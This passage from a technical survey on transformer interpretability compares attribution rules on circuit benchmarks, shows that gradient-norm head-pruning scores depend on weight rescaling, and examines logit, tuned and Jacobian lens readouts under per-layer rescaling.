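The ordinary derivative only partly explains the low scores in the "Plain" column. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, also uses the ordinary derivative throughout, but takes it at a random point between the altered and the original prompt. It averages 1.31, as much as GIM, with the same number of backward passes. Integrated gradients averages 0.82 with five sampled points on the path and 1.30 with ten. On the names task with Qwen, the five extra points raise the score from 0.25 to 1.37. The number of sampled points, which papers often mention only in an appendix,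 can therefore matter as much as the choice between two named rules.

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark with four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks using numbers, months, weekdays and hours, all run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the agreement tasks, the plain gradient scored between 1.10 and 1.26 and AttnLRP between 1.09 and 1.25. On the arithmetic tasks, the plain gradient scored 0.14 on all four, which is below a random ranking, while AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. The effect of changing the backward rule can therefore depend heavily on the type of task, even within a single model.

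### Whether the named components change

A score can change a lot even when an analyst would pick out the same heads. Arora and colleagues compared whole rankings on MIB and found that those from the weak gradient methods differed clearly from their best method's ranking for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. The stronger methods, including AttnLRP and expected gradients, ranked both kinds of component much as the best method did. A ranking can therefore fail the benchmark by misplacing an MLP block, even if it identifies the right heads.

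Researchers published a circuit for the names task in GPT-2 in 2023, so the methods' rankings of individual components can be checked against it. The methods largely agreed on the circuit's key components, apart from the plain gradient's treatment of MLPs. They disagreed on head 6 in layer 9, which AttnLRP ranked high but integrated gradients, expected gradients and direct interventions on single components ranked among the lowest. Whether that head counts as important therefore depends on the method, even for the same model and task. The methods consistently ranked head 2 in layer 11 very low, although the published circuit includes it as a backup for other heads.

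Liang and colleagues came closer to testing which tokens an analyst would name. They compared DeltaTrace with AttnLRP and five other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that covered long-text retrieval, variable tracking, questions that combine several facts, and mathematics.

On RISE, a deletion score for which lower is better, DeltaTrace beat AttnLRP on 12 of the 13 tasks and was the best of all seven methods on 10. The difference was often large, such as 0.07 against 0.29 on multi-step questions and 0.23 against 0.37 on mathematics. The exception was the task with eight keys to look up, where AttnLRP scored 0.38 and DeltaTrace 0.43. DeltaTrace also uses a second run as its reference and AttnLRP does not, so these results can't be credited to the backward rule alone.

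Liang and colleagues also measured recall, the share of annotated evidence that a method ranks among its top tokens. With the top 10% of tokens selected, DeltaTrace's recall across six retrieval tasks was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than that of FlashTrace, a method that follows the importance of tokens through a long response. A gap of 24 points means that, on average, at least 24% of the evidence was in DeltaTrace's selection but not in FlashTrace's, so the selected tokens did change here. But FlashTrace is a different kind of method, so the gap doesn't come from the change of backward rule alone.

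### Why leave-one-out misses redundancy

These experiments all use an intervention as the standard for judging credits. Different interventions give different results, and redundancy is the clearest reason. The rule whose credits best match one intervention is therefore not necessarily the right rule.

In the example of attention self-repair, either of two tokens is enough for an output of 1, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, as though neither mattered. Starting with both removed and restoring one raises the output from 0 to 1. In a contrasting case, the output is 1 only if both tokens are present.

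| How the analyst measures one token's effect | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it while the other is present | 0 | 1 |
| Restore it while the other is absent | 1 | 0 |
| Average the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row reports real interventions on the same model. A rule that gives each redundant token a credit of 0 matches the first row exactly, and a rule that gives each 0.5 matches the third. No further experiment can show that one row is the true effect, because the rows describe different situations. The average treats both tokens fairly in both cases, but it can't distinguish the two cases.

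This kind of redundancy also occurs in real models. Edin and colleagues looked for attention patterns in which several positions contributed substantially, and deleted the two largest scores separately and together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured these effects within the attention computation, before later layers could compensate, so the redundancy must have been in the attention itself. In a full run, later components could compensate too, hiding even more of the effect of a single removal.

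In the cumulative-removal test on BERT, leave-one-out's own ranking has a deletion gap of 0.78 on SST, slightly below both LRP rules, and 3.14 on IMDB, less than half of what either rule achieves. A rule that reproduced leave-one-out perfectly would therefore rank first on agreement with leave-one-out but below both LRP rules on deletion gap. Part of the difference on IMDB may arise because the test removes tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out masks them one at a time. Redundancy is another plausible reason, since a long review can express its verdict several times and so still convey it after losing any one word. You et al. similarly suggest that CP-LRP improved so little on IMDB because longer texts contain more correlated words.

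The same thing happens on MIB when the analyst ranks components by intervening on each in turn. The analyst can either replace a component's activation in the original run with its activation from the altered prompt, which is a form of removal, or restore its original activation in the altered run. Over the twelve rows, the removal scores average 1.15, while the restoration scores average 0.28, which is close to the score of a random ranking. Restoring a single component probably achieves little because these tasks need several components at once, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

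AttnLRP's average of 1.32 is higher than either. On the names task with Llama, it scored 1.88, against 0.42 for removal. With GPT-2, removal scored higher, 1.55 against 1.40. On this benchmark, single interventions often gave a worse ranking than the gradient methods that approximate them, because the parts of a good circuit have to work together. Analysts often justify gradient methods by their lower compute requirements, and single interventions took between 63,000 and 144,000 runs per task here.

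### Choices inside the yardstick

Even when an analyst removes components in groups, the choice of replacement activations can change the result. AttnLRP and expected gradients score almost the same on MIB when the replacements come from the altered prompt. When Arora and colleagues used zeros instead, AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients. Neither replacement is neutral, because zero may be an activation that the component never produces, and activations from an altered prompt retain some of the component's information.

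The ranking of backward rules also depends on the metric. CPR gives half of its weight to circuits that contain more than half of the components, although researchers usually want small circuits. Arora and colleagues therefore added compactness, which measures how often a partial circuit still favors the original answer and uses a logarithmic scale for size to give small circuits much more weight. AttnLRP beats expected gradients by 0.01 on average CPR but scores lower on compactness, 0.43 against 0.46. For the names task in GPT-2, GIM is the best of the six rules on CPR and RelP+QK is the best on compactness.

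Arora and colleagues propose a method that optimizes the metric directly, using gradient descent to adjust its ranking so that partial circuits keep a large logit difference. Its average CPR is 2.06, far above that of every backward rule. They also trained a version to change the answer by replacing the top components, instead of preserving it by replacing the others. Each version did better on the test that matched its training. A high score is good evidence that a ranking serves the purpose built into the test, but it would be odd to infer that the winning method has found the components' true shares of credit.

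### Choosing a rule on this evidence

Methods that hold attention constant do better than AttnLRP in one of these comparisons and worse in another. In BERT, CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, clearly on SST and marginally on IMDB. RelP holds attention constant in the same way, but does worse than AttnLRP in eleven of the twelve MIB rows. The two experiments differ in the type of model, in whether tokens or components receive credit, and in the evaluation measure, so they can't show which difference caused the reversal. For now, anyone who recommends treating attention as constant, or propagating credit through it, needs to specify the intended use.

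The results justify rejecting a plain gradient taken at a single point as a way to find the components that a Llama model needs for arithmetic, because it ranks them worse than chance. AttnLRP, GIM and integrated gradients with enough steps are better starting points for ranking components in models like those in MIB, but their rankings only help choose which components to test. Low credit under any of these rules is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, particularly for MLP blocks, where the rankings differ most.

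When backward rules assign different credit to a component, as they do for head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2, the analyst can remove it alone and then together with the heads that might serve the same function. If only the joint removal changes the model's answer, the model can do without this head as long as the others remain, which neither a high nor a low credit expresses.

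## Gradient scores for heads and weights under rescaling

The backward rules compared so far assign credit to inputs and activations. Engineers who prune a model, removing some of its attention heads or neurons to shrink it, sometimes use a simpler score: the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. They take a large gradient as a sign that the component matters. Kim shows that this score is gauge-dependent, and that an analyst can use this dependence to rank a trained model's heads in any order without changing the model's function.

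### Opposite effects on queries and keys

If an analyst multiplies a head's query matrix and any query bias by a positive number $c$, and divides its key matrix and any key bias by $c$, every attention score stays the same, with or without RoPE. Such rescalings are a small part of the ways a head's weights can change without changing the model's function. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes this full freedom as a fibre of equivalent weights over each distinct model.

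The gradients do change. Adding a small matrix $\delta$ to the new query matrix $cW_Q$ has the same effect as adding $\delta/c$ to the original $W_Q$, so the loss $L$, the error that training reduces, responds $1/c$ times as strongly. For the keys the factor is $c$:

$$\nabla_{W_Q'} L = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla_{W_Q} L, \qquad \nabla_{W_K'} L = c\,\nabla_{W_K} L.$$

The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let $a$ be the squared norm of the original key gradient and $b$ that of the original query gradient. The head's joint score $S$ then satisfies

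$$S(c)^2 = a\,c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.$$

For example, if one head has $a = b = 4$ and another has $a = b = 1$, their squared scores at $c = 1$ are 8 and 2. Rescaling the second head with $c = 3$ raises its squared score to 9 + 1/9, about 9.1, so it ranks first. Any $c$ above about 2.81 or below about 0.36 would reverse the order.

The score has a minimum but no maximum. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so $S^2$ cannot fall below $2\sqrt{ab}$. It reaches this value at $c^2 = \sqrt{b/a}$. The first head's score is already at its minimum of 8, so only raising the second head's score could reverse the order.

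### Any ranking is possible

Kim's theorem covers two or more components, each made of a pair of weight blocks. It assumes that the loss is differentiable, that both gradients in every pair are nonzero, and that the analyst can rescale each pair by its own positive factor without changing the function or the loss. Under these conditions, the analyst can produce any strict ranking of the joint scores by choosing the factors.

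The proof uses the missing maximum. The analyst picks a number $T$ above the minimum score of every component, and assigns the targets $T + \varepsilon$, $T + 2\varepsilon$ and so on in the desired order, for any positive $\varepsilon$. To give a component the target score $t$, the analyst writes $x = c^2$ and solves

$$a x^2 - t^2 x + b = 0,$$

which has a positive solution whenever $t$ is above the minimum. The factors do not interfere with one another, because each rescaling leaves the function and therefore the other components' gradients unchanged.

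Kim applied this construction to a layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads. The logits moved by less than $10^{-5}$, and no prediction changed.

The theorem applies to values and output projections as well as to queries and keys. Heads that share keys also share a factor, so the theorem then ranks groups of heads. It also covers the channels of a gated MLP. Channel $j$ adds

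$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)\,u_j\,w_j$$

to the stream, where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are numbers computed by the two input branches and $w_j$ is the channel's outgoing weight vector. The factor $c$ multiplies $u_j$ and divides $w_j$. On $g_j$ it would not cancel, because SiLU is not linear.

### Which scores are affected

The theorem does not apply to many gradient-based scores, including the input gradient. As a check, Kim rescaled the heads of an image classifier and compared its input gradients before and after on 32 images. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.99998.

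A weight multiplied by its own gradient is also unchanged by rescaling, since $(c\theta)(g/c) = \theta g$. The same is true of the activation times its gradient in the relu example. Molchanov and colleagues' pruning scores from 2017 and 2019 use such products. Michel and colleagues' 2019 score for attention heads uses the derivative with respect to a mask that multiplies the head's output. Since the gauge does not affect that output, it does not affect this derivative either.

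Mixing coordinates can still change the individual products, as it did for the two linear units in the opening section. It can make some of them negative, so a score that sums the products' absolute values can change even though the total credit does not.

The theorem is therefore a problem for methods that use the gradient norm alone, such as *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026). This method scores each head by multiplying the gradient norms of its query, key and value matrices, removes the head with the lowest score, recomputes all the scores and repeats. With about 20% of its heads left, a BERT model pruned this way still had an accuracy of 90.08%, compared with 96.82% before pruning.

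Rescaling the queries and keys does not affect this score, because the factors $1/c$ and $c$ cancel in the product. Rescaling the values and the output projection changes the score, because multiplying $W_V$ by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$ and the score has no output-matrix term to cancel that factor. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix therefore halves its score, and using different factors for different heads can again produce any ranking.

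### Rankings before and after rescaling

Kim's audits measure the effects of particular rescaling factors, while the theorem establishes only what is possible. Each audit rewrites a model, checks that its outputs are the same and compares the gradient scores before and after. The main set has 66 audits on models trained for GLUE, a collection of language tasks. DistilBERT, BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa classify film reviews in SST-2. RoBERTa also handles MNLI (inference between sentences), QNLI (question answering) and MRPC (paraphrase detection).

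Each audit rescales either the query-key pairs or the value-output pairs in one layer, with a different factor between 0.125 and 10 for each of the layer's 12 heads. No prediction changed in any of the 66 audits. The median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was 1/3, so two of the three had changed. The overlap in individual audits ranged from none to complete.

Drawing both sets of three heads at random from twelve would also give a median of 1/3. However, the rewritten scores do keep some of the original ranking. In a separate set of 324 DistilBERT audits, the average overlap under the same range of factors was 0.51, about twice the 0.25 expected by chance, and smaller factors reduced the overlap less.

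| Range of factors | Average top-3 overlap | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

DistilBERT was less sensitive than the other models. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the average overlap in the larger models ranged from 0.56 for RoBERTa on MNLI to 0.74 for ELECTRA.

The problem also occurs outside text classifiers. Under the widest range of factors, the median overlap was also 1/3 in an image classifier and in two GPT-2 language models, and 1/2 in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Kim also rescaled the MLP channels in three TinyLlama layers, each with 5,632 channels. Between 34% and 42% of the top 128 channels stayed in the top 128. Chance would give about 2%, so the scores kept some information about the channels, but rescaling still replaced more than half of the selection.

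### Pruning different heads from the same model

To test whether these differences matter, Kim ranked all the heads in a model together and removed the lowest 15%, once using the original scores and once using the rewritten ones. The largest difference in accuracy came from ELECTRA on SST-2, where the two rankings selected 22 heads each and differed in four of them. Accuracy was 50.92% after pruning with the original scores and 94.84% after pruning with the rewritten ones, close to the intact model's 95.18%. An untrained classifier in another of Kim's runs also scored 50.92%, so the model pruned with the original scores could probably no longer distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. That pruning removed every head in the last layer, while the other left two of them in place.

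This was the largest accuracy gap in 14 such audits, even though the two selections of heads agreed more closely than in any other. Kim measures agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For ELECTRA it was 18/26, or 0.69. The median was 0.52, which for two selections of 22 heads means that seven, or about a third, differ. The resulting loss of accuracy varies with which heads change and how much performance on the task depends on them.

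Kim does not give a typical accuracy gap for the 14 audits, but a separate experiment with RoBERTa shows how widely the gaps, measured in percentage points, can vary. The experiment rescaled only values and output projections, by factors between 0.5 and 2.

| Task | Agreement on lowest 15% | Accuracy gap after removing them | Agreement on highest 15% | Accuracy gap after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
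| SST-2 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 18.47 |
| MRPC | 0.63 | 17.89 | 0.33 | 7.35 |

On SST-2, the highest-ranked heads changed a lot, but removing either set gave almost the same accuracy. An engineer who only wants a smaller SST-2 model could therefore ignore the disagreement, though a researcher trying to identify the model's most important heads would have to account for it.

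Guo and Sheridan recompute their scores after every removal because rankings become outdated as a model changes. Recomputing does not remove the dependence on the gauge. Kim removed 28 of RoBERTa's 144 heads on MRPC in four rounds, recomputing the raw gradient scores in each round. When the lowest-ranked heads were removed first, the final selections had an agreement of only 0.19, although the accuracies were similar (89.22% and 89.95%). When the highest-ranked heads were removed first, the agreement was 0.24 and the accuracies were 68.63% and 82.11%.

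### Clipping and training steps

Some private training methods limit how much any one example can affect a model. They clip each example's gradient, shrinking it if its norm exceeds a threshold, and then add noise. In the 66 GLUE audits, Kim set the threshold at the median gradient norm of the original model. After rescaling, a median of 20.8% of examples switched between clipped and unclipped, with a range of 6.25% to 50%.

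Most of this change comes from the overall size of the gradients. In a larger set of DistilBERT audits, the order of the examples by gradient norm hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998 under the widest range of factors), but the median norm rose by a factor of 3.5. The threshold was the original median, so half of the examples started above it, and if every norm rises past it, the other 50% change status. Resetting the threshold to the new median would probably undo most of the changes. The privacy guarantee is the same in either gauge, but a fixed threshold distorts the training gradients by a different amount in each.

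The gauge also affects what a training step does. Let a query matrix and a key matrix each consist of the single number 1, and let the loss have a gradient of 1 with respect to their product. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step of gradient descent changes the product by about −0.2. If the analyst first rescales with $c = 3$, the same step changes it by about −0.1 × (9 + 1/9) = −0.91, leaving out a small term that is the same in both cases. In general, the first-order change to the product of two matrices $B$ and $A$ is

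$$-\eta\,\big(c^2\, B\,\nabla_A L + c^{-2}\,\nabla_B L\, A\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ multiplies $B$. A raw gradient norm is therefore a reasonable measure of how strongly the next step will act on a particular set of weights. Training with AdamW does not remove the dependence on the gauge. In one RoBERTa layer, Kim converted the optimiser's stored averages correctly to the new gauge, and the resulting change to the product was still 3.5 times as large.

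### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a product $BA$ to a weight matrix and training only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the product is the sum of $r$ pieces, each a column of $B$ times the matching row of $A$. Some compression methods order these pieces, called rank coordinates, by importance and discard the least important.

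Kim trained three DistilBERT adapters with $r = 16$ and three RoBERTa adapters with $r = 8$, then rescaled their coordinates. The median overlap among the 12 highest-scoring coordinates was 0.42 for DistilBERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa. Clipping decisions changed for a median of 8% of examples for DistilBERT and 15% for RoBERTa. When the lowest-scoring quarter of coordinates was removed, the median agreement between selections was 0.40 for DistilBERT and 0.46 for RoBERTa, but the median accuracy gaps were only 0.34 points and zero. Many of these coordinates were therefore probably dispensable, and the scores did not identify a unique set of them.

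Mixing the coordinates causes a deeper problem. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ preserves the product. Kim proves that only rescaling and reordering preserve the individual pieces. Suppose the product is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which one can split in two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

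Both sums are valid sets of LoRA coordinates. Deleting the first coordinate removes a matrix of norm 1 in the first case and one of norm about 10 in the second. Kim shows that the norm of a coordinate's piece can take any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of the product, so even the result of an intervention on "coordinate 1" depends on the analyst's choice of basis.

### Four remedies

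Canonical balancing extends to paired matrices the gauge fixing that Terin uses for relu neurons. Before measuring any gradients, the analyst rescales each pair with

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert W_K\rVert}{\lVert W_Q\rVert}},$$

multiplying the queries by $c$ and dividing the keys by it, so that both matrices have the norm $\sqrt{\lVert W_Q\rVert\,\lVert W_K\rVert}$.

The path-normalised score leaves the weights alone and multiplies each block's gradient norm by the norm of the block itself:

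$$I_{\text{path}} = \sqrt{\sum_p \lVert \theta_p\rVert^2\, \lVert \nabla_{\theta_p} L\rVert^2},$$

where $p$ runs over the weight blocks of a head. The factors cancel in each product, and the calculation needs only the usual backward pass.

Neither remedy covers arbitrary mixing. For that, Kim derives a quotient-space score, which treats all factorisations of the same product as one object. With $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the gradients with respect to $A$ and $B$, and with $P_B = B^\top B$, $P_A = AA^\top$ and $\Psi = D_A A^\top$, it is

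$$I_{\text{quot}}^2 = \mathrm{tr}(P_B^{-1} D_A D_A^\top) + \mathrm{tr}(P_A^{-1} D_B^\top D_B) - \mathrm{tr}(P_A^{-1}\Psi^\top P_B^{-1}\Psi).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms measure the effect of changing each factor, and the third subtracts the part counted in both. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers and the gradient with respect to their product is $z$, the three terms are $z^2 + z^2 - z^2$, so the score is the absolute value of $z$. For matrices, the score is the size of the gradient with respect to the product, restricted to changes that keep the product's rank at $r$. The score applies to an adapter or a head as a whole, so it cannot be used to rank coordinates inside one. It also requires the loss to depend on the factors only through their product. This rules out queries and keys under RoPE, because their attention scores also depend on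 the rotation between them.

Ablation, the fourth remedy, removes component $j$ and measures the change in the logits $z(x)$:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert z(x) - z_{\setminus j}(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. It works for whole heads in any gauge, but it needs a separate run of the model for every component.

In all 66 GLUE audits, balancing, path normalisation and ablation each gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling. Algebra guarantees this, so the agreement mainly confirms that Kim implemented the scores correctly and does not show that they select the right heads. In the four-round test on MRPC, removing the lowest-ranked heads after balancing gave 88.24% in both copies, slightly worse than either run with raw gradients. Pruning with Guo and Sheridan's gauge-dependent score also worked better than pruning with attention entropy,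 a gauge-independent measure of how widely a head spreads its attention.

Balancing is also a choice, and a different choice can change how heads rank. Suppose two heads have balanced weights, with $(a, b)$ equal to (9, 1) for the first and (4, 4) for the second. Their squared scores are 10 and 8, so the first head ranks higher. An analyst could instead rescale each head to minimize its score, which is an equally well-defined standard form. The squared scores would then be $2\sqrt{9} = 6$ and $2\sqrt{16} = 8$, so the second head would rank higher.

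### Does anyone rescale a trained model?

Kim calls the factors between 0.125 and 10 used to rescale heads a deliberate stress test. Kim also measured how unbalanced the heads are in eight public checkpoints, seven text classifiers and one image classifier. Averaged over the checkpoints, the median ratio between the larger and smaller norm in a pair was 1.02 for queries and keys and 1.09 for values and outputs. The largest ratio in any head was 1.43. Balancing would require factors only between 0.837 and 1.077.

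These measurements largely support the objection. Factors that close to 1 can change a head's raw score by at most about 20%, so they can only reorder heads whose scores are within a factor of about 1.4 of each other. Kim describes the range from 0.5 to 2 as the closest test to natural variation, but that range is much wider than any in the checkpoints. The four-round test compares the published weights with their balanced version more directly. Both ended at 68.63% when the highest-ranked heads went first, and they ended one point apart when the lowest-ranked went first.

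Training gives some reason to expect this near-balance, since idealised gradient descent keeps a pair that starts small and balanced close to balance. Weight decay also favours balance, because it penalises the sum of the squared norms, which is lowest when they are equal. In Kim's own three-epoch fine-tuning run, the median and maximum ratios stayed the same to three decimal places. But all eight checkpoints are classifiers, and some heads in Morrow's small language model lost their balance under AdamW.

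Kim also replies that compression tools routinely rewrite models. If an engineer rescales a model to make it easier to quantize and then prunes it by raw gradients, the rescaling may change which heads are removed. Kim did not test a full pipeline of this kind, and not every rewriting would have this effect. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, rotate each head's value vectors to spread out unusually large activations, and fold the reverse rotation into the output matrix. In a short test on LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights, their method, which also rotates the MLP activations, lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.16 to 5.45. Rotating a head's value vectors preserves the norm of each matrix and of its gradient, so it would not change Guo and Sheridan's score or Kim's raw head scores, although it would change a score for any single coordinate.

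For a published classifier that nobody has rescaled, the raw gradient norm can be a workable pruning heuristic, and an engineer can check the result by measuring accuracy after removing the heads. This check does not show that the removed heads matter least to the function, because the same heads could have the largest gradient norms in a rescaled copy of the model that computes the same function.

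## Lens readouts of intermediate layers

The common lenses all end with the model's final normaliser and unembedding matrix, so some of their results do not depend on the gauge. Because the normaliser removes differences in vector length, an analyst can rescale the stream at a layer without changing which tokens the logit lens or the Jacobian lens ranks highest. But rescaling does change the matrix inside the Jacobian lens, and a different rewriting of the weights changes the direction of the vectors that analysts take from a lens to add a concept to the stream or remove it.

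### Three lenses

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the final steps directly to the stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, first applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ that the analyst trains for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix $J_\ell$ of average derivatives instead:

$$\begin{aligned}
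\text{logit lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))\\
\text{tuned lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))\\
\text{Jacobian lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))
\end{aligned}$$

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 and defined its matrix as

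$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Each derivative measures how a small change in the stream at position $t$ affects the final stream at the same position or a later one. Averaging the derivatives over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. If the early layers store "Mars" in a different direction from the one the unembedding uses, and the later layers usually convert the first direction into the second, $J_\ell$ includes that conversion. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which assumes no conversion is necessary.

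The three lenses can produce different readouts of the same computation. Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on the unstated word "Mars". From lower to upper layers, the Jacobian lens's top token was "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below layer 58 (with layers numbered from 0 to 100). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, presumably because its training favors giving the answer as soon as it can be guessed.

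The team then assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. On every set, the Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than the logit lens or the tuned lens, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. At predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst. Whether one lens is more accurate than another therefore depends on what the lens is supposed to recover.

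### A different scale at each layer

Mazaheri asks which lens quantities would stay the same if the stream had a different scale at each layer. Count attention and the MLP as separate blocks, so that each block computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell-1})),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for whatever the block adds. Now choose any positive number $a_\ell$ for each block, and build a second network whose stream is $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$. The normaliser removes the factor before $F_\ell$ receives its input, so the new block only has to rescale the two terms of the sum:

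$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{a_\ell}{a_{\ell-1}}\,\tilde h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(\tilde h_{\ell-1})) = a_\ell h_\ell.$$

If the last block is number $L-1$, the final normaliser removes the factor $a_{L-1}$, and the logits are the same for every input.

The Jacobian matrix changes. One unit in the new stream at layer $\ell$ corresponds to $1/a_\ell$ units in the old one, and any effect on the final stream is $a_{L-1}$ times as large, so

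$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_{L-1}}{a_\ell}\,J_\ell, \qquad \tilde J_\ell\,\tilde h_\ell = a_{L-1}\,J_\ell h_\ell.$$

By the second equation, the transported vector changes only by a positive factor, which the normaliser removes, so the Jacobian lens gives the same probabilities as before. $J_\ell$ changes only if the factors vary with depth, since using the same factor at every layer makes the ratio 1.

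Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by setting the factor to 1 below layer 20 and to 2 from layer 20 upward. The formula predicts that the matrix doubles at layer 19 and stays the same at layer 20. The mean of its diagonal entries changed by factors of 2.0000 and 1.0000. No logit moved by more than $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, and no percentile rank in the lens readout moved by more than $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$, which is rounding error in the 32-bit floating point (fp32) he used.

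In bf16, the 16-bit format many models run in, the same test showed a discrepancy of about 3%. This format keeps only two or three significant digits, and its rounding errors accumulate across the layers. The discrepancy could come from rounding or from a small real failure of the identity, so a bf16 test can't confirm that the identity is exact.

Mazaheri concludes that any quantity that grows or shrinks with $J_\ell$ as a whole cannot support a claim about the model. The norm of $J_\ell$ is one such quantity. Suppose it is 8 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 30. Setting $a_{10} = 4$ and leaving the factors at layer 30 and at the end at 1 makes both norms 2. An analyst could give the norms any profile across depth by choosing every factor this way. Mazaheri does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his formula.

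*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines the energy of a pair of positions as the squared norm of the derivative between them, and reports that total energy in Qwen3-8B falls from the early layers to the late ones. Rescaling multiplies every energy at layer $\ell$ by the same number, $(a_{L-1}/a_\ell)^2$, so the fall across layers depends on the scale of the stream. Rescaling doesn't change the paper's finding that a small share of the pairs holds most of a layer's energy.

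Experiments also give reason to distrust the size of the matrix. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tracked the unstated word "Italy" in a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Qwen3.6-27B, a lens spanning 39 layers looked useless by overall measures. Its top token matched the model's output 2% of the time, and its matrix had a size of 0.46, where the identity matrix has size 1. The lens still showed "Italy" clearly. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times, a lens from one pass to the next reproduced the overall state better but did not show "Italy".

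### Why a tuned lens has to be refitted

A tuned lens does not share this invariance, because its bias stays the same when the stream is rescaled. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, one for each coordinate of the stream. If $h_\ell = (2, 1)$, $A_\ell$ is the identity and $b_\ell = (0, 2)$, the lens passes (2, 3) to the normaliser and ranks the second token first. Tripling the stream gives (6, 3) + (0, 2) = (6, 5), so the lens now ranks the first token first, even though the model's output has not changed. Mazaheri therefore requires an analyst to refit a tuned lens after rescaling. Here, dividing $A_\ell$ by 3 is enough.

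Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the linear part of their tuned lens hardly differed from the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias. A lens whose predictions come mostly from the bias is especially sensitive to the scale of the residual stream.

### Is this a gauge change?

Mazaheri acknowledges that the rescaled network lies outside the standard architecture. In a standard transformer, the skip connection adds the old stream with a weight of exactly one, so the rescaled network needs an extra multiplier in every block to apply the factor $a_\ell/a_{\ell-1}$. It computes the same function as the original network, but an analyst can't obtain it by changing the original's weights, so the rescaling is not a gauge change in the strict sense.

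Researchers can compare Jacobian norms across the layers of one standard transformer with some confidence, because the architecture does not allow the residual stream to be rescaled by a different factor at each layer. The result still depends on how the network is built, and could differ in another network that computes the same function. Comparisons between architectures are less reliable, because their residual streams may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to what they represent.

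The tuned lens, by contrast, can need refitting after a gauge change even within the standard architecture. Multiplying the embeddings and every block's output weights and biases by the same number rescales the whole residual stream without requiring an extra multiplier. This is a gauge change, apart from the effect of the small constant in the normaliser. It leaves $J_\ell$ unchanged but changes the size of $A_\ell h_\ell$ relative to $b_\ell$.

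### Percentile ranks and logarithmic ranks

A rank in the readout survives rescaling, but the analyst still has to choose a scale on which to average and compare ranks. If $n$ tokens score higher than the concept in a vocabulary of size $V$, Mazaheri's percentile rank and logarithmic rank are

$$R = 1 - \frac{n}{V-1}, \qquad L = -\log_{10}(1+n).$$

$R$ and $L$ always give the same result for which of two readouts ranks the concept higher, but they can differ on which of two improvements is larger. In Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, moving from rank 10,001 to 5,001 raises $R$ by 0.020 and $L$ by 0.30, while moving from rank 101 to rank 1 raises $R$ by 0.0004 and $L$ by 2.0. The first improvement is 50 times as large as the second when measured by $R$, but the second is almost seven times as large as the first when measured by $L$.

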